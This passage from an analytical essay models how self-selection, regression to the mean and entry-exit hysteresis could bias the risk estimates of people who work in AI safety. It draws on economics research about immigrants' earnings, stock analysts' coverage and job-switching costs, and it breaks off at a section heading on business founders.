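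ρ is also much harder to measure without assuming a normal distribution. Williams reports that Heckman and Honoré proved that data from a single point in time on who works where and for how much are enough to recover the joint distribution of earnings in both occupations if it is normal, but not if that assumption is dropped. A single survey of people inside and outside AI safety has the same weakness. It contains no direct information about how worried the members would have been if they had joined at random.

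### What better pay should do to the average

Higher pay increases everyone's *X* but doesn't change their estimates. If it raises the share who enter in the running example from 13% to 30%, with ρ still at 0.5, the bias falls to 0.87 and the field's average falls to about 4.6%. The original members still average 6.5%, but those who joined because of the higher pay average only 3.6%.

The average fell from 6.5% to 4.6% without anyone changing an estimate, though an observer who saw only the averages might conclude that the field had become less worried. Heckman (2021), in *Generalized Roy Model*, calls such shifts compositional effects. When the price of a skill changes in one sector, people move between sectors, which changes each sector's workforce but not the distribution of skill in the whole population.

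The model therefore implies that as pay in AI safety rises, newcomers should give lower estimates than earlier entrants gave when they joined, which researchers could test. Higher pay for other work would have the opposite effect. If AI companies raised it until only 5% of people chose safety, the field's average estimate would rise from 6.5% to 8.7%.

A pay rise that benefits some people far more than others would also make *X* vary more, which would lower ρ. If ρ fell from 0.5 to 0.4 as the share entering rose to 30%, the average would fall to 3.9% instead of 4.6%.

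Comparing the field's veterans with its newcomers in a single survey could mislead, as early studies of immigrants' pay did. Barry Chiswick found in the 1970 US census that immigrants who had arrived long ago earned more than recent ones, and that immigrants' pay overtook natives' after 10 to 15 years. He concluded that immigrants adapt quickly. Borjas pointed out that earlier immigrants might have had higher earning power from the start. He added the 1980 census to follow the same arrival groups over ten years, and found that most groups' pay had grown more slowly than Chiswick's comparison predicted.

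Williams gives an even clearer example from the early twentieth century. In a simple comparison, new immigrants held occupations that paid $1,200 less than those of natives, and the gap seemed to close over time. Once Abramitzky, Boustan and Eriksson accounted for the year of arrival, the initial gap shrank to $400. When they followed the same individuals from census to census, the gap disappeared, because many immigrants in poorly paid occupations had gone home and dropped out of the later figures.

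In AI safety, a single survey after the pay rise would find veterans averaging 6.5% and newcomers 3.6%. Higher pay could produce this gap by attracting less worried people, but a reader could easily take it as proof that years of study make people more worried. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to record people's estimates when they join and keep surveying the same people, including those who leave.

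Comparing newcomers with their predecessors would also have to allow for progress in AI. AI systems have improved quickly, and if that raises everyone's estimates of the risk while salaries are rising, newcomers could be more worried than their predecessors even though better pay attracts people who are less worried. It would be fairer to compare people hired in the same year by organisations that had raised pay with those hired by similar organisations that had not.

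### What researchers earn and what they give up

Pay in AI varies enough to make such effects plausible. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* gives rough figures of $50,000 a year for postdoctoral researchers, a million dollars for researchers at the leading companies and over $30 million for a few stars. These figures are for AI researchers in general, but if safety teams at the leading companies are paid anything like their colleagues, someone could join one without being especially worried, whereas someone who turned down a million dollars to work at a charity or university would need a strong reason.

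Organisations with lower pay should then have more worried staff. In Bensinger's 2021 survey, MIRI's few respondents were far more worried than OpenAI's, which fits this prediction if OpenAI paid more. But MIRI's reputation for pessimism would attract worried people at any salary.

Economists have studied directly whether researchers will give up pay for work they value. It is hard to tell from salaries alone, because abler people get better offers of every kind. Suppose one biologist could earn $130,000 in a job that lets her pursue and publish her own research or $140,000 in one that does not, and a less able biologist could earn $90,000 or $100,000 in the same two kinds of job. Both would lose $10,000 by choosing research. If only the abler one chooses it, comparing their salaries makes research appear to pay $30,000 more.

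Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by comparing several job offers made to the same postdoctoral biologist. Jobs that were more scientific paid less, even when he left out academic posts. This result depended critically on comparing offers made to the same person.

Stern's finding shows that motives other than money can be strong enough to let employers pay less, but it doesn't reveal ρ for AI safety. If safety researchers accept lower pay because they think a catastrophe is likely, ρ is high. But ρ is low if they accept it because they enjoy the work, since that motive has little to do with the risk. Salary data would look the same in either case. To tell the two apart, researchers could ask AI experts to estimate the risk and then to name the lowest salary at which they would take a particular safety job. If ρ is high, the most worried experts should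 accept much larger pay cuts than the rest.

### When the danger looks too great to reduce

All these versions assume that a higher estimate of the risk makes a person more inclined to enter the field. Beyond some point, a higher estimate may make her less inclined, because someone who thinks a catastrophe is almost certain may conclude that her work would make no difference and spend her remaining years on something else.

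A success curve shows why this could be reasonable. Suppose that one person's work lowers the log-odds of catastrophe by a small amount δ (delta), whatever the risk is to begin with. On the logistic curve that links log-odds to probability, the slope at a probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), so her work lowers the probability by about

*p*(1 − *p*)δ

This is 0.25δ if the risk is 50%, 0.09δ if it is 10% or 90%, and 0.02δ if it is 2% or 98%. The same work therefore prevents about twelve times as much risk when the risk is 50% as when it is 2% or 98%.

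MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* uses this reasoning in a fictional dialogue about a company that plans to build drones that buy and sell goods. A security expert puts the odds at 1,000,000 to 1 against the company making them secure. Good advice might multiply the odds of success by five, but they would still be 200,000 to 1 against, and the chance of success would round to 0.0% with or without the advice. The expert would rather help a project with a 15% chance of success. Multiplying that project's odds by five would raise its chance to 47%, a gain about 80,000 times as large.

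If a person joins whenever her work would reduce the risk by at least 0.09δ, she will join at any estimate of the risk between 10% and 90%. This rule produces both the running example's entry threshold and an upper cut-off, without a separate assumption about despair.

The argument also depends on why a person puts the risk at 50%. She may think the outcome is finely balanced, or she may think it is already settled but not know which way. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* illustrates the difference with two council votes. Lobbying seems more worthwhile when many small changes could swing the vote than when the result looks predetermined one way or the other.

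In the model, someone who gives equal weight to a world with a 1% risk and a world with a 99% risk estimates the risk at 50%. But her work would lower the risk by only 0.0099δ in either world, about a twenty-fifth of the reduction in a world with a 50% risk, so she would stay out. Because the slope is greatest in the middle, this kind of uncertainty always makes the expected benefit of the work smaller than *p*(1 − *p*)δ. A person's estimate alone is therefore an imperfect guide to whether she finds the work worthwhile, which again lowers ρ.

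### A field without its most pessimistic people

To find the bias when both extremes stay out, return to the case in which belief alone decides entry. Let *a* be the height of the lower cut-off above the truth and *b* the height of the upper one, both in standard deviations of private error. The products of values and curve heights from *a* upwards add up to φ(*a*), and those from *b* upwards add up to φ(*b*). Subtracting the second sum from the first leaves the people in between, so

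selection bias = σ × (φ(*a*) − φ(*b*)) / (Φ(*b*) − Φ(*a*))

The denominator is the share of people who enter. The bias is positive when the lower cut-off is closer to the truth than the upper one, because the curve is then higher at the lower cut-off. With cut-offs at 10% and 90% and a σ of 1.5, the results are as follows.

| True risk | Share entering | Entrants' average | Average of those who stay out |
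|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | 19% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 50% | 27% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 86% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 70% | 67% | 95% |
| 98% | 13% | 81% | 98.6% |

If the true risk is 2%, the upper cut-off excludes only about one in 5,000 of the people who would otherwise have joined, and the entrants' average stays at 19%. Even if everyone with an estimate above 50% gave up, the average would fall only to 18%. The cut-off matters more when private errors are larger. With a σ of 3.0, about as large as the spread among the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, it lowers the average from 42% to 35%, which is still far above 2%. Someone who believes the true risk is low therefore can't rely much on futility to argue that the field is accurate.

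If the true risk is 50%, the bias is zero, because the cut-offs exclude as many people for being too worried as for not being worried enough. If the true risk is 80%, the field underestimates the danger, with an average estimate of about 67%. In that case, nearly everyone who stays out does so because they think the situation is hopeless, and outsiders are more alarmed than people in the field.

Futility also means that the share who enter is no longer enough to recover the true risk. A share of 13% is consistent with a risk of either 2% or 98%. To tell which, an observer would also need members' estimates, which average 19% when the risk is 2% and 81% when it is 98%.

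The prediction about pay also changes. Suppose better pay halves the benefit a person requires before joining, from 0.09δ to 0.045δ. The cut-offs then move outwards to 4.7% and 95.3%. If the true risk is 2%, most newcomers come from the sceptical side and the field's average falls from 19% to 11%. If the true risk is 80%, most come from the despairing side and the average rises from 67% to 73%. So if newcomers were more worried than existing members, that would be weak evidence that informed people in general put the risk above 50%.

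### Do people give up?

The evidence that hopelessness keeps people out of AI safety is mostly anecdotal. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* describes people who share the pessimism of MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and see no decent chance of helping humanity survive the century. It says that human psychology, unfortunately, often leads them to do nothing instead of whatever has the best chance of working. They might abandon alignment research and lie in bed depressed, or spend a big tech salary on short-term pleasures.

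Yudkowsky wrote that when the odds are very bad, "it may be hard to feel motivated about continuing to fight". He suggested thinking of the work as helping humanity die with more dignity. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* objects to this framing but still recommends carrying on. An out is a card that would turn a losing hand into a winning one, and the post suggests looking for the equivalent in AI safety, such as alignment strategies that might work or talented people who could do good research.

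Some attitudes could remove the upper cut-off. A person who cares equally about every unit of log-odds, rather than every percentage point, will value the same work as highly at a risk of 99% as at 50%. So will someone who works for the salary or out of a sense of duty.

Yudkowsky and others felt a need to argue against giving up, which suggests that some people are tempted to, but not how many do. MIRI's staff gave high estimates of the risk, which shows that some people work on the problem even when they expect to fail. But a survey of employees leaves out the pessimists who never applied, so it can't show how often pessimism deters people.

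Researchers could find those people by surveying everyone who seriously considered a career in AI safety, such as those who asked for careers advice or attended an introductory course. If futility keeps some people out, those who decided against the career should include one group with very high risk estimates and another with low ones. Reporting only their average estimate could hide both groups, because the high and low estimates would partly cancel.

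## After entry: falling estimates, exit and the cost of leaving

In the models so far, each person estimates the risk once and then decides whether to join the field. Real members keep reading and revising their estimates for years. If chance errors helped bring them in, their later estimates should fall on average, through regression to the mean. Researchers can test this prediction without knowing the true risk.

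### How far estimates should fall

Suppose that everyone in the running example, inside and outside the field, studies the question afresh a few years later. Let *r* be the share of a person's private error that persists. Her new estimate is

second estimate = θ + σ(*rZ* + √(1 − *r*²)*V*)

where *Z* is her original error in standard deviations and *V* is a new standard normal error unrelated to it. The square root keeps the spread of estimates in the whole population at σ, so *r* is also the correlation between people's first and second estimates.

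Entry depended only on *Z*, which averages λ among the entrants, while *V* averages zero. Their second estimates therefore average θ + *r*σλ, and

average fall = (1 − *r*)σλ

In the running example, σλ is 2.45. If *r* is 0.5, the entrants' average falls by 1.22 in log-odds, from about 19% to 6.5%. If *r* is 0.75, it falls only to 11%. The people who stayed out had slightly negative errors on average, so their average estimate rises, from 1.4% to 1.7% if *r* is 0.5. The optimizer's curse implies the same kind of fall when an analyst re-estimates the option she chose.

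If belief was only one reason for joining, the fall is only ρ times as large. With a ρ of 0.5 and the same share entering, the entrants' average would drop from 6.5% to 3.6%. Shared error doesn't shrink, so a field's estimates may still be wrong after they stop falling.

Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, uses the same formula for patients whom a health programme selects for extreme measurements. He also shows large regression to the mean among health plan members with one of three chronic illnesses, for which no programme existed. The most expensive fifth cost $20,000 to $27,000 each in one year and $7,000 to $10,000 in the next, while the cheapest fifth went from under $300 to between $4,700 and $8,000. The formula assumes that measurements are normally distributed, and in one skewed set of health scores it predicted a change of 3.4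 points when the real change was 8.3.

A member who has already shrunk her estimate correctly can't expect it to fall, since she would then have to lower it today. In the earlier example with two equally likely worlds, everyone with alarming evidence put the risk at 16.4%. If each of them then gets a second, equally reliable piece of evidence, their average falls to 12.6% in the world where the true risk is 2% and rises to 17.4% in the world where it is 20%. More people join in the second world, so the changes cancel out over all members in both worlds. For members who reason this well, the direction in which their average moves is evidence about the true risk.

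### How group pressure would differ

Group pressure and motivated reasoning should keep estimates up after people join, whereas regression to the mean should bring them down.

The spread of estimates can help distinguish these explanations. If members move halfway towards the group's average, that average stays at 19% and the standard deviation of their estimates halves, from 0.64 to 0.32. If they form new estimates with an *r* of 0.5, the standard deviation more than doubles, to 1.34, because the entry threshold no longer cuts off the lower half of the curve. So regression to the mean should make a group of entrants less worried and increase their disagreement.

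Both could happen together. If members formed new estimates averaging 6.5% and then moved halfway back towards 19%, they would average 11%, the same as with an *r* of 0.75 and no pressure. A researcher who observed only the average could not tell which had happened. She could measure *r* separately by asking people for two estimates, some months apart, before any of them joined.

### How leaving hides the fall

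Even without group pressure, a survey of the field could miss the fall completely. Suppose *r* is 0.5 and, as before, anyone whose new estimate is below 10% leaves the field and any outsider whose new estimate is above 10% joins. A population of 1,000 people would then split into these four groups.

| Group | Number | Average of first estimates | Average of second estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members who stay | 47 | 22% | 22% |
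| Members who leave | 82 | 18% | 3.1% |
| Newcomers | 82 | 3.1% | 18% |
| People outside both times | 789 | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The original 129 members' estimates now average 6.5%, as the formula predicts. But the field again has 129 members whose estimates average 19%, so two surveys a few years apart would give identical results.

Following the same individuals doesn't help if the researcher loses touch with those who leave. The 47 who stay averaged 22% when they joined and average 22% now, since the rule selected them in the same way both times. The estimates of the colleagues who left fell from 18% to 3.1%, but they are no longer on the mailing list. The survey would also find veterans more worried than newcomers, with averages of 22% and 18%, as it would after a pay rise. Financial analysts create a similar gap in the record when they stop covering the stocks they dislike.

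### The data a test would need

As when comparing veterans with newcomers, a researcher would need estimates recorded before entry and later answers from everyone who joined, including those who left. If everyone answered, the researcher would need about a dozen entrants for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 19% to 6.5%, or nearly fifty entrants if ρ is 0.5. But only 13% of people in the example join, and the researcher wouldn't know in advance which ones would, so the study would have to recruit roughly 90 people in the first case and 360 in the second.

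She would also need a comparison group, because news about AI changes everyone's estimates. If events raised all estimates by 1.22 in log-odds while private errors halved in both groups, the entrants would still average 19%, but the outsiders would rise from 1.4% to 5.5%. The gap between the groups in log-odds would halve, as it would after any news that affects both groups equally.

People who gave high estimates but stayed out for other reasons, such as pay, would be an even better comparison. Linden recommends random assignment for health programmes, since regression to the mean should then affect both groups equally. An AI safety training programme with too many good applicants could admit some of them by lottery. If the admitted applicants later gave higher estimates than those turned away, the difference would come from what happened after entry, which could be learning or group pressure.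 Where a programme admits everyone above a certain score, Linden suggests instead comparing people just above the cut-off with those just below it.

Medical researchers already do this calculation for probabilities. *Variability in non-invasive tests*, a study of liver disease, looks at patients who scored above a cut-off and then had a second test. For two of the scores, which predict the probability of disease, it calculates the expected regression to the mean in log-odds, converts it to percentage points and subtracts it from the observed change. A study of AI safety entrants could use the same method once it had the two sets of estimates.

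### What the existing panels contain

Several studies have surveyed the same people about AI more than once, but none of those below tracks people as they enter and leave safety research. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote in 2019 to all 352 machine-learning researchers who had answered a 2016 survey, and 84 replied. In both surveys, 68 of them rated how good or bad human-level AI would be for humanity on a scale from −2 to 2. Their average rating was 0.48 in 2016 and 0.47 in 2019.

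Selection should not make estimates fall in that group, because people didn't enter the sample out of worry about AI. The panel is more useful for estimating *r*. The standard errors reported by Zhang and colleagues imply a correlation of about 0.4 between a person's two answers, assuming the answers were equally spread out in both years. With an *r* of 0.4, the entrants' estimates in the running example would fall from 19% to 5.1%. This is only a rough guide, because the question covered all of AI's effects and three quarters of the original respondents didn't reply to the second survey.

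Over shorter periods, much more of the error seems to persist. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, in April and May 2023. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, a gap of 5.3 in log-odds. If the project had halved the gap, the groups would have had to start at about 78% and 0.008%. It is much more likely that most of the original difference remained after two months of discussion.

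Estimates can also rise in a single evening. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard book event where Soares, MIRI's president, argued that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction and Kestin presented counterarguments. The 89 people who answered both before and after had chosen to attend, and their average estimate was already 50.5% before the event. It rose to 56.9% an hour later. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

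An hour is too short for people to form a fresh estimate, so the rise isn't evidence against regression to the mean. But it shows that persuasion or social pressure could offset a fall, at least for a while. If regression had been strong, the highest first estimates should also have fallen the most, but first estimates didn't significantly predict who changed their mind. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, so their later views are unknown. Field's short readings barely moved experts' opinions, and he didn't check whether the small shifts lasted either.

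Surveys of machine-learning researchers offer a rough way to check whether a fall in safety researchers' estimates reflects news that affects everyone. *2022 AI expert survey results* reports that the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2022. A fall among safety researchers over those six years would therefore have been hard to attribute to reassuring news, although the two surveys questioned different people. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel may be a better source because it questions the same experts repeatedly, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes makes it possible to track how individuals update. If enough panellists move into or out of safety work, the panel could supply both estimates from before entry and a comparison group.

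### Why people wait to join and wait to leave

The members in the table above left as soon as their estimates dropped below 10%, but few people would give up a career that quickly. A model can allow for this by setting the exit threshold below the entry threshold. Economists have explained why a sensible person would have two thresholds.

Suppose Hana's present job is worth 8 units a year to her. She values a year of AI safety work at one unit for every percentage point of risk, so she would prefer safety work if she put the risk above 8%. Retraining would cost her 6 units, or 0.6 units for each of her ten remaining working years. If she expected never to revise her estimate, she would join if it was above 8.6% and, once inside, leave if it fell below 8%.

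Now suppose a major study will appear in a year and will move her estimate up or down by five percentage points, with equal probability. If she puts the risk at 10%, joining now instead of waiting gains her 2 units in the first year. But there is an even chance that the study will lower her estimate and she will return to her old job, wasting the 6 units she spent on retraining. That expected loss of 3 exceeds the gain of 2, so she should wait. She should join at once only if her estimate is above 11%.

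If Hana is already in the field and puts the risk at 6%, she loses 2 units by staying another year. But if she leaves, there is an even chance that she will want to return and have to retrain, which is again an expected loss of 3 units, so she should stay. She should leave immediately only if her estimate is below 5%. The prospect of news has widened the gap between her thresholds from less than one percentage point to six.

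*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) showed that the rule of investing whenever benefits exceed costs ignores the value of waiting, which can be large. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, extended the analysis to firms that can enter and leave a market. While active, a firm earns a price *P*, which follows a random walk, and pays a running cost *w*. It pays *k* to enter and *l* to leave. An idle firm is valuable partly because it can enter later, and an active firm partly because it can leave later, so Dixit treats each as an option to acquire the other.

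Let *V*₀(*P*) be the value of an idle firm and *V*₁(*P*) the value of an active one. At the entry price *H* and the exit price *L*, the gain from switching must exactly cover its cost:

*V*₁(*H*) − *V*₀(*H*) = *k*

*V*₀(*L*) − *V*₁(*L*) = *l*

The two value curves must also have the same slope as each other at *H* and at *L*, since otherwise the firm could gain by switching slightly earlier or later. These four conditions determine *H* and *L*. The entry price is higher than *w* plus the interest on *k*, and the exit price is lower than *w* minus the interest on *l*.

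Suppose the running cost is 1 a year, entry costs 4, leaving is free, the interest rate is 2.5%, and the price has no trend but typically moves by 10% a year. A firm that ignored the value of waiting would enter at a price of 1.10 and leave at 1. Dixit's equations, which include that value, put entry at 1.47 and exit at 0.77. Between those prices, firms neither enter nor leave. Even with an entry cost of 0.05, less than three weeks' running costs, this range runs from 0.93 to 1.08.

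*Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1992) starts from the observation that real firms often seem to stay in business for long periods while they lose money. Economists call it hysteresis when behaviour depends on past events in this way. *Hysteresis losses in economics* (2015) traces it to costs that firms can't recover, such as those of building a brand or paying off staff.

For a person who might work on AI safety, the estimate of the risk takes the place of the price, and the salary she could earn elsewhere is part of the running cost. To enter, she may have to retrain, move to another city and build a new reputation. If she leaves, she may lose friends, and a public reputation for warning about AI is of little use in most other jobs. Her old employer may no longer want to hire an engineer after five years away.

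Her past training affects her decision only because she might have to repeat some of it if she left and then changed her mind. What she has already spent on it isn't a reason to stay, because she can't get it back either way. The band would be narrow if she could return easily, and it is widest for people who expect their estimates to change a lot.

Research might be an exception. In *'Reverse Hysteresis'* (Weeds, 1999), a firm running a research project with unpredictable outcomes may abandon it early, sometimes while still expecting a profit. If safety researchers quit in the same way, the exit threshold would be closer to the entry threshold than Dixit's model implies, and fewer doubters would remain in the field.

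### Five people and three rounds of news

Gita, Hugo, Ines, Jonas and Kofi put the risk at 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 20%. The entry threshold is 10%, so only Kofi works in the field at first. Then alarming news triples everyone's odds. A year later the news turns out to be a false alarm, and the odds return to where they were. In the third year, reassuring news halves them.

In the table, "one threshold" means that people also leave below 10%. "Band" means that they leave only below an exit threshold of 3%.

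| | At the start | After the alarm | After the correction | After the reassuring news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 1% | 2.9% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Hugo | 2% | 5.8% | 2% | 1.0% |
| Ines | 4% | 11% | 4% | 2.0% |
| Jonas | 8% | 21% | 8% | 4.2% |
| Kofi | 20% | 43% | 20% | 11% |
| Members, one threshold | Kofi | Ines, Jonas, Kofi | Kofi | Kofi |
| Their average | 20% | 23% | 20% | 11% |
| Members, band | Kofi | Ines, Jonas, Kofi | Ines, Jonas, Kofi | Jonas, Kofi |
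| Their average | 20% | 23% | 8.8% | 6.9% |

The false alarm has no lasting effect with one threshold, but with the band it triples the size of the field. Ines and Jonas stay after the correction, although neither would join with the estimates they now hold. Ines leaves in the third year, but Jonas is still in the field at the end, with an estimate of 4.2%.

The same news could also arrive in a different order, with the reassuring news first, then a false reassurance that divides everyone's odds by three, and finally a correction that triples them again. Everyone ends with the same estimate as before, but Jonas never reaches 10% and so never joins, and Kofi, whose estimate never falls below 4%, never leaves. The field consists of Kofi alone, with an average of 11% instead of 6.9%. Two fields with the same entry threshold, drawn from populations with identical beliefs, can therefore report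 different averages because a temporary scare changed who belongs to one of them.

### How reluctance to leave changes the average

The same thing happens in the running example without any news. If the 1,000 people again form second estimates with an *r* of 0.5, but members leave only when their new estimate is below 3%, 94 of the original 129 stay instead of 47, and their average estimate is 11% instead of 22%. The same 82 newcomers join, so the field has 176 people with an average estimate of 14%, compared with 129 people and 19% under a single threshold for joining and leaving.

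Everyone with an estimate above 10% is a member in both cases. The band adds 47 people with estimates between 3% and 10%, who average 5.6%. The field's average is therefore closer to the truth when leaving is hard, and regression to the mean is easier to see because fewer of the people who changed their minds have left. But members who stay mainly for their friends might not tell a pollster about their doubts, which would hide the fall in their estimates.

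Costs that people can't recover also make them slower to join, which raises the average. Suppose that without these costs everyone would join and leave at a single threshold of 5.5%, midway between 3% and 10% in log-odds. The field would then have 241 members with an average estimate of 12%. With the costs, the average starts at 19% and drops to 14% after the second round of estimates. In this example, the reluctance to join raises the average more than the reluctance to leave lowers it.

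The band also makes it harder to recover the true risk from the share who enter. An observer who saw 176 members out of 1,000 and assumed a single threshold of 10% would infer a true risk of 2.7% instead of 2%. That error is small, but it would be larger after a scare like the one that brought in Ines and Jonas. She could avoid it by counting only recent entrants, provided she also knew how many people outside the field could have joined.

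### When people who leave stop looking

The model so far has assumed that people outside the field revise their estimates as often as members do. In practice, someone who decides that the risk is small has little reason to study it again. Outsiders' original errors would then remain, so the slight rise predicted in their estimates would not occur.

A member who overestimates the risk keeps studying it and will probably correct her error, but someone who underestimates it leaves or never joins, and so never corrects hers.

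Suppose that the true risk is 20% and that members form a completely new estimate every year, so *r* is zero. Anyone whose estimate is below 10% leaves or stays out, and never estimates the risk again. Of 1,000 people, 706 are members after the first year, 498 after the second and 351 after the third. The members' average estimate stays too high, at 34%, while the people outside average 4.1%. If a pollster asked all 1,000 for their latest estimate, the average would be 20% after the first year but only 9.4% after the third. The average falls because the low estimates are never revised, even though every estimate came from an unbiased method.

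The effect is much weaker if the true risk is 2%, because most people start outside the field and their estimates are nearly right. The average of everyone's latest estimate would fall from 2% to no lower than 1.4%. Former members are therefore least reliable as a check on the field when the true risk is high. A researcher who surveys them could reduce the problem by asking when each one last studied the question, and by giving them the same new evidence as current members before asking for another estimate.

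## Occupations where the outcome became known

Nobody can compare estimates of AI catastrophe with the true risk, but researchers have checked people's beliefs against outcomes in two other occupations. Stock analysts forecast earnings that companies later announce. Business founders bet on their own skill, and their businesses then survive or close.

### Analysts who drop the stocks they dislike

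Analysts at brokerage firms forecast companies' earnings and advise investors to buy, hold or sell their shares. On average, their opinions turn out too favourable. An obvious explanation is that analysts exaggerate to please the companies, but *Self-selection and analyst coverage* (McNichols and O'Brien, 1997) tested whether they instead say what they believe but speak mainly about companies they like.

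*The Trouble with Good News* (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 1997) describes a study of 523 analysts at 129 brokerage firms, covering 3,774 companies. The study compared the stocks an analyst had just begun to cover with those she kept and those she dropped. According to Scherbina's summary of the results in *Why the Stock Market May Underweight Bad News* (2002), analysts were more likely to give a "strong buy" rating to newly added stocks than to their other stocks, and the stocks they dropped had lower ratings than the ones they kept.

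Ratings alone don't show whether analysts were sincere, so McNichols and O'Brien also looked at how the companies performed. Return on equity, a company's profit relative to its shareholders' capital, was highest for newly added stocks, followed by stocks already covered, dropped stocks, and stocks that none of the analysts covered. If analysts had chosen stocks purely because of their own errors, the four groups should have performed about equally well, so some of their enthusiasm was justified. Michel and Pandes (2012) describe a literature divided over whether analysts are overly optimistic or savvy stock-pickers. Analysts who choose stocks based on a noisy but informative impression would be both.

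The earnings forecasts are the best evidence of sincerity. If analysts had talked up new stocks to win business, their forecasts for newly added stocks should have been more inflated than their last forecasts for stocks they were about to drop, but they were less inflated. The last forecasts before a drop were probably so inflated because analysts lowered their opinions afterwards and never published the lower figures. A survey of AI safety similarly misses members who became less worried and left. Even analysts who kept covering a stock were slower to report bad news, with a median of 127 days between downgrades of a stock and 98 days between upgrades.

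An analyst's choice of which stocks to cover can also be informative in itself. *Uncovering Expected Returns* (2016) assumes that analysts with limited time strongly prefer to cover companies that perform better, and uses their coverage as evidence about future returns. This resembles inferring the true risk from the share of people who enter a field, but it is easier with stocks because a researcher can list every company that analysts could have covered.

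### More disagreement, more bias

The published forecasts for any one company come from a self-selected group, because analysts with a low opinion of the company tend to keep quiet. According to Scherbina, they may do so because their employers earn far more from investment banking than from trading commissions, and potential banking clients dislike negative research. Companies can also stop talking to analysts who criticize them. She cites a newspaper report that AOL stopped returning calls from two analysts who had downgraded its stock in 2001.

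In her model, each analyst bases a forecast on shared information and a private signal, and withholds it if it falls too far below what the shared information implies. The average published forecast is then too high by the standard deviation of the forecasts times an inverse Mills ratio, as in the threshold model.

Suppose a company will earn $2.00 a share, analysts' forecasts follow a normal curve centred on that figure, and everyone with a forecast below $1.80 keeps quiet.

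| Standard deviation of all forecasts | Share of analysts who keep quiet | Standard deviation of published forecasts | Average published forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 2.3% | 9 cents | $2.01 |
| 20 cents | 16% | 16 cents | $2.06 |
| 40 cents | 31% | 28 cents | $2.20 |

When the standard deviation doubles from 10 to 20 cents, the bias rises about tenfold, from 0.6 to 5.8 cents. An investor can't see the missing forecasts, but the published ones disagree more when the bias is larger. In Scherbina's version, this holds as long as private signals are less reliable than the common information.

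She tested the prediction on American companies from 1983 to 2000, using stocks that cost at least $5 and had at least two analysts. There were about 1,400 such stocks at the start and almost 3,500 by the end of 1999. She sorted them into five groups by how much analysts disagreed, and followed the average forecast as the annual earnings announcement approached. Forecasts for the most disputed stocks started out the most inflated and fell almost three times as fast as those for the least disputed. Among the largest companies, forecasts for the most disputed stocks fell less than twice as fast.

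Selective silence may not be the only cause. Scherbina acknowledges that analysts may deliberately start the year with inflated forecasts and lower them gradually. The highest forecast for a stock falls much faster over the year than the lowest, which she regards as important evidence for silence. But the lowest forecast falls too, and under her model alone this would mean that analysts keep quiet even when their forecasts are somewhat above the true average, which is hard to believe. A mixture of silence and inflated forecasts would fit better.

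Some investors don't seem to correct for the missing pessimists. When analysts disagreed a lot about a company, its shares tended to do badly around its earnings announcement. Disagreement predicted this only to the extent that it predicted the error in the average forecast, which is what we would expect if investors took that average at face value. The result is provisional, because Scherbina had not yet adjusted her standard errors to account for estimating part of the relationship in an earlier step. If it holds, even people with money at stake can overlook selection that they could have learned about from years of past forecasts.

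### Sincere optimism or deliberate distortion

Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, tried to separate sincere optimism from an intent to mislead by comparing what analysts tell two audiences. Small investors tend to follow recommendations literally and ignore changes in earnings forecasts, while large investors discount the recommendations and react to the forecasts. An analyst who sincerely likes a company should be favourable in both, but one who wants to mislead small investors has reason to inflate only her recommendations.

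They looked especially at affiliated analysts, whose employers had recently helped the company sell shares. Sincere selection should be strongest in this group, since a bank is more likely to finance a company it thinks well of. But affiliated analysts also have the most to gain from flattery. The data ran from 1994 to 2002 and covered about 2,500 companies.

| | Affiliated analysts | Other analysts |
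|---|---|---|
| Recommendation above the average of recent recommendations | 69% | 54% |
| Earnings forecast above the average forecast | 39% | 35% |
| Link between an analyst's recommendations and her forecasts | Higher recommendations with lower forecasts | Higher recommendations with higher forecasts |

The difference in the first row is large. The one in the second row is not statistically significant, and affiliated analysts' forecasts were actually lower on average. Affiliated analysts also waited 91 days longer than others before downgrading a "strong buy", although they updated their earnings forecasts just as quickly. Neither link in the last row is quite significant on its own, but the difference between them is narrowly significant.

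Analysts can do a company a favour by forecasting low, because the company can then announce better earnings than expected. Analysts whose banks had led a company's first sale of shares were more likely to make a final forecast below the actual figure. This result was weaker when Malmendier and Shanthikumar left out the period after August 2001, when the press began to report heavily on analysts' conflicts of interest.

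They conclude that other analysts may be expressing their true beliefs, but that sincere optimism can't explain how affiliated analysts behave. Sincere optimism better explains one group of affiliated analysts, those whose banks went on to help a company sell shares within the next year or two. These analysts were more favourable in both their recommendations and their forecasts, although they may have been trying to win the company's business.

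The gap between 69% and 54% gives a rough idea of how much affiliation matters for recommendations, but these results don't show how much of analysts' total optimism is sincere and how much is deliberate. Both figures are relative to what other analysts say, so they leave out any optimism that all analysts share, including whatever results from pessimists keeping quiet. McNichols and O'Brien's results suggest that selection causes part of that shared optimism, but don't show how much.

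Researchers could apply the same method to AI safety by comparing the estimates that people in the field give donors and the public with the forecasts the same people make anonymously when rewarded for accuracy. If the field attracts people who sincerely believe the risk is high, both sets of estimates would be high, whereas exaggeration for an audience would raise only the first. Rewarding accuracy about a catastrophe would be difficult, so the comparison would have to use questions that can be settled sooner.

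### Founders who overrate themselves

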